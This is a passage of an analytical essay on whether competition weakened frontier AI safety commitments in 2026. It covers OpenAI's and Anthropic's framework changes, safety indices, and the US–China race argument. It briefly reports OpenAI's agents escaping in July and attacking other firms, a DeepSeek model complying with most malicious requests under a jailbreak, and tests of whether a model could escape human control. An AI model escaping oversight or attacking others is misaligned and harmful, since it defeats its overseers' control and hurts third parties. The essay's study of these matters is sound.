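The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording. The framework's list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with," comes from the neighbouring column, where it describes one of the risks. Elsewhere the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a High-capability model also has long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's reading the separate cybersecurity rule would add little. Long before the dispute, an outside commentary on the new text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards, which matches the Midas Project's reading. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed its interpretation in the system card, and a model would probably need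 some persistence to carry out the sabotage the rule is meant to prevent.

The claim that the model lacked autonomy is also doubtful. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also described the model's hacking results as a sign of improved "long-horizon autonomy," and reported that US government testers had seen the model keep making progress after tens of hours of work. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and conceded that this would not satisfy its own standard for internal safeguards, so if the rule applied, OpenAI had not met it.

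The evidence that competition played a role in this case is only circumstantial. Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to win back the lead in AI coding, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason for anything it did. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. Gallagher puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, and investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. A short lead in the coding market could plausibly earn the company far more than the fine, so the fine alone gives it little reason to wait.

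### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic named competition much more openly when it rewrote its own framework. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update so far.

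| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security is in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | The strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
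| Standard for more capable future models | Numbered safety levels, the higher ones mostly undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each deployment | Risk reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Outside review | Roughly yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus a review of the risk report itself if it covers very capable models and Anthropic has redacted it heavily |

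Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the danger is contained, and it would delay until its own precautions were as good as theirs. Anthropic promises no delay if the race is close and even one rival is careless, which is when the economic argument predicts that companies will cut corners.

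Anthropic's old policy also had an exception, in a footnote about rivals. The company had promised to pause unless a rival's conduct made that pointless. Under the revised policy, it promises to pause only if its rivals are behind or behaving well. It did keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain or improve them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: its tests could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The policy adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company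 could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

By Anthropic's own account, competition weakened a written promise. It is less clear whether competition had weakened any actual safeguard. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful companies paused while careless ones continued, had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." If crossing a threshold would force a ruinous slowdown, everyone involved has a reason to decide that the model is just below it, so a strict promise can bias the evidence that is supposed to trigger it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had ruled that Claude Opus 4.6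 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, while admitting that such rulings were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

An earlier change is harder to defend this way. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter level of protection, it also narrowed that level's security requirements. The list of attackers the company had to guard against had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this revision minor. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient," and reads version 3 of the policy as giving up on hard commitments altogether.

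Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which adds little because any company is free to do so. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, still has the appendix on competitors.

### How outsiders grade the companies

Individual cases may mislead, since watchdogs have no reason to write about promises that companies kept. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, tries to compare companies more systematically in its AI Safety Index. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mostly on public documents and a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got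 a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral received failing grades.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger thresholds. This is useful evidence that Anthropic's revision was part of a wider retreat. The grades should be read more cautiously. Three of the four companies that did not answer the survey failed, so the index may partly measure willingness to disclose. The panel also included prominent researchers already worried about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger.

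Mistral objected that the approach penalises open-weight developers. It argued that its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The first argument is a fair criticism of any indicator that assumes the developer runs the model. It is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a criminal who downloads the model also decides which controls to use. It also gives no reason why an open-weight developer could not publish the tests it ran before release.

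The index grades companies' policies and disclosures, not whether they kept their promises. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, tracks that, but only patchily. It compares published commitments with releases and asks the companies about apparent gaps. This can establish a breach, but it produces no score or compliance rate, and the group chooses which cases to examine. Gallagher also cites Bengio and colleagues' finding that outside assessments of compliance remain limited. These sources don't yet show what share of its safety promises the industry keeps.

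Experts think competition is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average of 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest of 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual, and a chance of 10% or less if organisations took practical precautions.

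These numbers are opinions, as the researchers stress. A catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are very different events. The definition given to the experts also described competition as a race that raises the risk of unsafe releases, so they were judging how bad such a race would be without testing whether competition had made any company less safe.

### When companies held back

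Commercial pressure does not always prevail. OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026. Its 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level of hacking ability, until it has specified safeguards for that level. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. By then it was also dealing with the July escape of its agents.

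OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. New monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched, and the security work caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays."

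OpenAI may not have kept its promise, since some Astra training continued under the stricter security rules. It could argue that "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the threshold, or that the new rules were the safeguards it had to specify. It also said it would revise the framework. Still, OpenAI did much more than a company that cared only about its next launch would have done. This may be because of the escape. After its own agents had attacked other firms, OpenAI had lawsuits and its reputation to worry about.

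In April 2026, without an accident of that kind to prompt it, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills. Not selling it to all its customers meant giving up sales, at least for a while. But a company that is ahead loses least by holding back, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that customers would have had to wait months for an equally skilled downloadable model. A wave of attacks using Mythos would also have hurt Anthropic, and news of a model too capable to release is excellent advertising. The decision shows that a leading developer can afford to restrict a release, but it is little evidence of what the same company would do if it were level with a careless rival.

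### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders make the broader claim that competition itself can spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but describes an opposing pressure. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

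This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and many of them worry about safety. But the claim comes from a chief executive describing his own company's influence. Anthropic could strengthen it by publishing how many recruits gave such reasons and what the other companies that tried to hire them changed afterwards.

There is better evidence that developers copy one another's safety policies. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. OpenAI acknowledges in the footnotes to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew some of its criteria from Meta. The market was not the only influence, since METR had introduced the idea behind Anthropic's policy and governments were pressing for such documents at the same time. Companies can also copy one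 another in weakening their policies. By May 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had provisions for lowering their safeguards if a rival did without them, though that alone does not show that either copied the other.

The Safety Index may itself create a small race to the top. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind it, told Axios that companies initially showed little or no interest in the survey, whereas five of nine completed it in 2026. Answering a survey takes little effort, so it would be stronger evidence of such a race if a company changed a practice to get a better grade.

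The evidence on whether customers reward caution is mixed. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in early 2026, in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Axios presented this as a sign that putting competition ahead of safety may not win over consumers. But Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause at almost the same time, and downloads rose anyway. Consumers seem to have noticed the public dispute with the government but not the change to a technical policy. If so, companies gain customers through the kind of caution that gets news coverage.

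Business customers have more reason to check how a model behaves. A company that lets an AI agent edit its accounts or software will lose money if the agent invents figures or deletes files, so it should be willing to pay for one that does neither. This gives developers a commercial reason to work on honesty and reliability, which overlap with safety. Some of that research could make a model both more useful to businesses and less likely to deceive its overseers.

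Demand for reliable products can support some safety work, but it can also discourage safeguards against misuse, because these inconvenience customers and mostly benefit other people. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the model answers flagged by OpenAI's filter for GPT-5.3-Codex were really dangerous. A security specialist doing honest work would run into many false alarms, and might well prefer a rival with a looser filter. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that among temporary safeguards that were equally acceptable on safety grounds, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least.

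### Other reasons for weaker promises

A company might loosen its safety rules because of competition, or because it has learned that a danger is smaller than it feared. Anthropic gave the second reason in 2024, when it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help would lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. That reason fits the 2026 rewrite of its rules poorly, because Anthropic complained then that it knew too little. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

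Faster tests could account for some of the shorter reviews at OpenAI. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous abilities the faster tests miss, perhaps by running them and the slower tests on the same model. Neither faster tests nor better knowledge would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both made their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. Those provisions are the clearest evidence of competitive pressure, though they tell us more about the companies' commitments than about their daily practice.

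The political climate is a more serious alternative explanation. Anthropic noted that governments had shifted toward economic growth and competitiveness, and a company that no longer expects regulation has less reason to prepare for it. But this explanation partly overlaps with the economic one, because regulation is the main way a careful company could be assured that its rivals will also wait, and competition weakens safety practice more without it. Tegmark adds that the companies helped create the problem by stalling broad regulation for years, and told Axios that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place."

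Regulation can also weaken companies' promises. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law, so a court could punish it for breaking any specific promise in that framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise vaguer promises even without competition. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that, according to Gallagher, defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI published a separate document for its legal obligations in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking its original framework.

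## The argument that rivalry with China rules out caution

OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their safety promises depend on what other companies do. Many American officials reason the same way about countries, and say it would be too risky for the United States to adopt strict AI rules or slow AI development while China keeps going. Their argument requires four premises.

1. A lead in AI gives a country decisive power.
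2. China is close behind and will not hold back.
3. Safety rules would slow American developers by enough to matter.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of hurrying.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If safety rules delayed the United States by only a few days, for instance, it could adopt them and stay ahead, however dangerous a Chinese lead would be.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements of the argument. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030."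 House Speaker Mike Johnson still made the case in September 2026. He said Congress would not lead on AI safety rules and called losing America's edge a "national security threat," according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now asks developers to slow their capability gains so that safety work can keep up. But he remains concerned about China, and argues in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) that democracies should slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If China got ahead, Amodei writes, it could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)."

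### What a lead would bring

The Wall Street Journal opinion piece *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025) predicted that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history." Similar beliefs have shaped policy for years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China partly out of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

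Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most detailed company statement of the case. It describes two ways a lead could turn into power. A government could start using a new model within weeks for military tasks such as finding security flaws or coordinating drones. AI could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and AI itself, so that a small lead grows into a large one.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but finds the step from a better model to military domination poorly explained. An army of AI-driven drones also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, and having a better model doesn't provide these. The United States leads in raw capability and China leads in open-model adoption, and neither country dominates the other as a result. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that developers had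 built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on the main model-sharing site.

Hacking offers the best real test so far, because a better model is useful there almost immediately. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, with the best American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One used 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none. The other was a simulated attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5.

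American developers had therefore held a clear lead in a militarily useful skill since at least April, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos. No public evidence suggests that this lead gave the United States decisive power over China. Much of the known use was defensive. For example, Anthropic writes that Mythos helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than they fixed in all of 2025. A government intent on attack might have gained more from the same lead, and secret uses would not appear in the public record.

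Abiri's main objection is that leads in AI don't last. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But although Chinese developers catch up quickly, they haven't taken the lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models following an average of seven months later.

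Whether such a lead matters depends on how the models are used. In a contest between hackers and defenders, a seven-month lead may help a great deal. But if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a better model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger.

A lead could become decisive if AI took over most AI research, leaving the leader's rivals permanently unable to catch up. Amodei writes that this process has begun and could outpace people's ability to control the systems. Rushing is therefore most dangerous in the circumstances where a decisive lead is most likely. As Bauschard points out, Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes it will keep obeying whichever government owns it.

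### How far behind China is

Estimates of the AI gap between the US and China differ widely, partly because they measure different things. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives several estimates that put China almost level. Caixin Global (2026) also reports near parity, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a much larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then.

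| Estimate | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | September 2026 | About 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | Reported October 2026 | Two to three months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About eight months |

CAISI used a method borrowed from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. The method assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. By this measure, the odds of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

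A ranking that relies on easy tests can make a gap that large look like a few percent. On one mathematics competition, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 78% and 44%, and on a set of difficult hacking challenges, 71% and 32%.

Who picks the tests also matters. DeepSeek's own results made its model look about as good as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's results put it level with one released eight months earlier. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

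Rankings change quickly too. Kimi K3 came third in the world on one index in July and ninth by September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026)

Seven or eight months is probably the best estimate of China's lag for the models on sale through mid-2026. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the race, but it chose its tests in advance and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results. Epoch AI's long-run average is close to CAISI's figure. Bloomberg's estimate is more recent and may reflect ground that China has gained since. But both CAISI and Bloomberg could miss models that American companies have held back. China Daily also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, as saying that Chinese models are still weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools.

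### Whether China holds back

China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. According to Abiri, developers must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values." Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment, and Chinese media blamed the delay on the rules.

Chinese officials also worry about speed. Before the rules took effect, they dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and by March 2025 they had registered 346 services. The rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say, so a model that could help someone build a weapon can still pass. Official concern has since widened. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that a government safety framework published in September 2026 explicitly covers loss of control over AI, and that officials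 plan a law on AI's full life cycle.

Chinese developers' safety record was poor until recently. According to an analysis cited by Thorbecke, developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the July 2026 tests.

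Several Chinese companies changed how they test and release models in the autumn of 2026, according to Thorbecke. Tencent published an 81-page system card that included outside tests for severe risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Z.ai reviewed a model's security before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept its strongest model closed. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so at least one Chinese company has given up some capability for safety.

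The claim that China will not hold back now needs qualifying, though the evidence is only a few weeks of progress described by one columnist, and a long system card does not show that the tests were good. The Chinese government also has a selfish reason for caution. Its minister of state security warned in September that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political system, and Thorbecke notes that a party so concerned with control has little reason to let AI operate unchecked.

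Officials in Beijing face the same argument about the United States. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, describes Washington as afraid that China will catch up if America slows, and Beijing as afraid of falling further behind. If each government cites the other's speed as a reason for its own, American haste helps produce the Chinese behaviour that is supposed to justify it.

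### What safety rules cost

Nobody in this debate offers a good measurement of what frontier safety rules cost. The most careful estimate, though rough, comes from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about bills such as California's SB 53. These bills require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test for mass-casualty risks, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers.

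The author guesses that the tests would cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of the training cost. He adds another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits. If the United States could train a model ten times bigger than China's best without the rules, it could still train one about 9.8 times bigger with them.

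The post also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2% increase in costs would use up three to six days of the lead. The author also considers a much worse case, in which ten requirements each add 10%. Together they would multiply costs by 2.6 and use up five to ten months, roughly the whole American lead. Enough rules could therefore matter, but the laws under discussion would have added far less cost than that.

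The calculation may leave out the time lost to waiting, since a law could make developers wait three months even if the tests cost little. Baidu waited six months, almost as long as the gap between the two countries. But a company waiting to sell one model can keep training the next, and it can meanwhile give the finished model to government agencies or trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Delaying a public release therefore hurts a company's sales much more directly than it hurts national security.

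Abiri goes further, arguing that good rules often speed up innovation. His evidence mostly comes from other industries. British financial firms that completed a supervised testing scheme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but regulators may have admitted the more promising firms. The median American review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows a regulator can become faster, but a 9.9-month review of every AI model would still last longer than America's lead over China. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be costly, citing an estimate that a 2010 banking law raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

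Some rules could matter more to the rivalry than frontier safety laws do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and employers to assess every year whether the AI they use discriminates. China hopes to win by using AI throughout its economy, so rules that discourage small American organisations from using AI might help China. Frontier safety laws barely affect those organisations. These laws might even protect the American lead, since SB 53 makes companies explain how they guard their weights against theft.

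### Why a Chinese lead might be worse

Anthropic's case against a Chinese lead in AI starts with repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, which limited how repressive they could be, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It adds that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had patched the flaws it found.

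These dangers are serious, and some might be very hard to reverse. A government that no longer needed human enforcers would have less to fear from its own population. Someone could reasonably accept a fair amount of extra risk to prevent that.

Anthropic also argues that a lead would give America more time for safety. If American and Chinese companies were level, they would feel pressure to skip precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, America could be more careful and would have more influence over safety in China. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors gives this some support, because in it a team that knows it is well ahead takes more precautions.

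A company's room for caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival, whatever that rival's nationality. In September 2026, models from four American companies ranked above the Chinese model Kimi K3. A year's lead over China would not give any of these companies a year's lead over the other three. They would probably spend that year racing each other unless an agreement or a law stopped them, and the China argument is most often used to oppose such laws.

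The fourth premise also compares the wrong things if it sets all the harm of a Chinese lead against a small safety rule. Dropping the rule changes the chances only a little. It is worthwhile if

p × H > q × K,

where p is how much dropping the rule reduces the chance of a Chinese lead, H is the harm such a lead would do, q is how much dropping the rule raises the chance of an AI catastrophe, and K is the harm of that catastrophe. If a Chinese lead would be half as bad as the catastrophe, p must be more than twice q. Advocates of speed tend to argue about H. If a rule costs America less than a week, p is close to zero, and even a very large H may not justify dropping it.

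A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before they succeeded. This is a problem for Anthropic's plan as well as for those who want to race, because both would try to widen the lead.

A harmful AI can hurt people in either country, no matter where it was built. Zhang and Du argue that the United States has a security interest in working with China to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents, which could spread through shared software and supply chains. They think the United States could do this without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down.

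### The reply that deregulation weakens the country that does it

Abiri, a law professor in China, accepts national security as the goal and argues that deregulation defeats it. He calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country should win first and fix the problems later. His argument is roughly that if the United States drops a safeguard to move faster, its companies gain a few months before Chinese developers catch up through published research, leaked weights, theft or staff who change jobs. Both countries then have the dangerous capability, as do criminals who can download it, and the safeguard is gone. China has loosened its own rules for the same reason, so each country is also exposed to the other's carelessness.

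Abiri expects the damage to change over time. His near-term worries are cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and governments would lack rules such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long run, countries could rush to deploy AGI that nobody can control.

Abiri's argument is strongest where the attacker is a third party. Terrorists are a threat whichever country leads in AI, and DNA screening protects Americans whether a terrorist used an American model like Claude or a Chinese one like Kimi. The argument is weaker for threats from the Chinese state, because being ahead could help the US defend itself. A rule that slowed American developers would then have a real drawback, which Abiri would need to weigh against its benefit.

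Critics of this position dispute how short-lived a lead is. Abiri himself cites a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that the first country to lead in AI will gain compounding advantages. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) criticizes Amodei, but its objection would also apply to strict regulation. Leavy thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open model that everyone else builds on. Rules that require inspections before release and an owner who can withdraw the model would threaten both routes. He says China is already ahead on open models and would gain from America's "self-sabotage."

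Leavy is right that a power to withdraw models would not work for open models. But most of the bills Astral Codex Ten discusses include no such power and call only for tests and reports.

Another difficulty for Abiri's argument is that American rules do not bind Chinese companies. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. American safeguards may therefore only postpone some dangers, but the delay is still useful. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That gives defenders some time to fix the flaws that a closed model finds.

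### Restricting chips instead of rushing

A country can stay ahead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The United States has restricted sales of both to China for several years. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

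Chip policy appears to affect America's AI lead over China far more than safety rules do. According to projections quoted by Astral Codex Ten, America would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell China some of its better chips, the ratio would fall to about two. By the blog's own conversion, a drop from 31 to two would shorten America's lead by more than a year, while the safety bills would shorten it by days.

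Someone whose main concern was China should care much more about chip controls than about safety regulation, so their position on chips is a useful test of sincerity. Sacks opposed safety regulation but also tried to loosen the chip controls. These positions could be consistent, since some people argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers. Astral Codex Ten replies that China has always tried to replace foreign technology and would use the imported chips while learning to make its own.

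The controls' effectiveness is less certain. Abiri notes that DeepSeek built a model comparable to one of OpenAI's on weaker chips, and suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Anthropic argues, however, that finding such efficiencies itself takes computing power, and that executives at Chinese companies say the chip shortage is their main constraint. It also accuses Chinese companies of closing the gap through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That is only slightly more than the gap CAISI measured in April, and well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants.

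Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they handicap its Chinese competitors. It has also given up some business for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

### What the argument has changed

The clearest policy shift came in early 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous." In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off," and warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for military and surveillance purposes. In July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

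Rivalry with China helped shape this policy, but so did domestic concerns. In 2024, before DeepSeek alarmed Washington, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Vance's warning about killing an industry would apply even without competition from China. When the White House asked for advice on the plan, companies cited the rivalry to support policies they would have wanted anyway. Google and OpenAI both argued against a patchwork of state AI laws, which are a nuisance to any company that operates nationwide. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on such laws in May 2025, but it was never enacted.

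Technology companies used the China argument long before the current race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing on privacy, which Abiri quotes, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Companies can use this argument against almost any rule, so their use of it is weak evidence that a particular rule would help China.

Europe's case is more mixed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, by up to 16 months in many cases. It said the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The Commission was clearly also concerned about competitiveness, since it had asked earlier that year how to reduce the Act's burden on smaller firms, and Washington was pressing its allies to deregulate. But the proposal did not postpone the Act's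 main duties for developers of the most capable models. The proposal is therefore better evidence that Europe feared for its economy than that rivalry had weakened frontier safety rules. The delay may not help the economy much either. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration and employment rules.

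The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is the hardest of these decisions to explain by rivalry with China. Rivalry could explain the disagreement over autonomous weapons, since a military that expects to fight an opponent that has them has reason to want them too, and to resist a supplier that forbids them. But mass surveillance of Americans, the other use that Anthropic refused, has much less to do with China. Labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk also pushed one of the best American models out of government work, which is odd if the aim is to compete with China. The officials involved seem to have cared at least as much about who decides how the government uses AI as about that competition.

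Competition between American companies then weakened Anthropic's position. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the label. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. Anthropic had argued as strongly as any company that democracies must stay ahead of China, but it still refused some uses of its models. Its refusal could not rule out those uses once a domestic rival was ready to replace it.

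## The 2026 attempt by rival companies to slow down together

If no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals, they could try slowing down together. Several American developers began to argue for this in the second half of 2026. They called it pacing: deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The months that followed are the best test so far of whether competitors can leave a race they say they dislike. But much of what happened was talk, and some of the promises had little to do with slowing down.

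### The July statement

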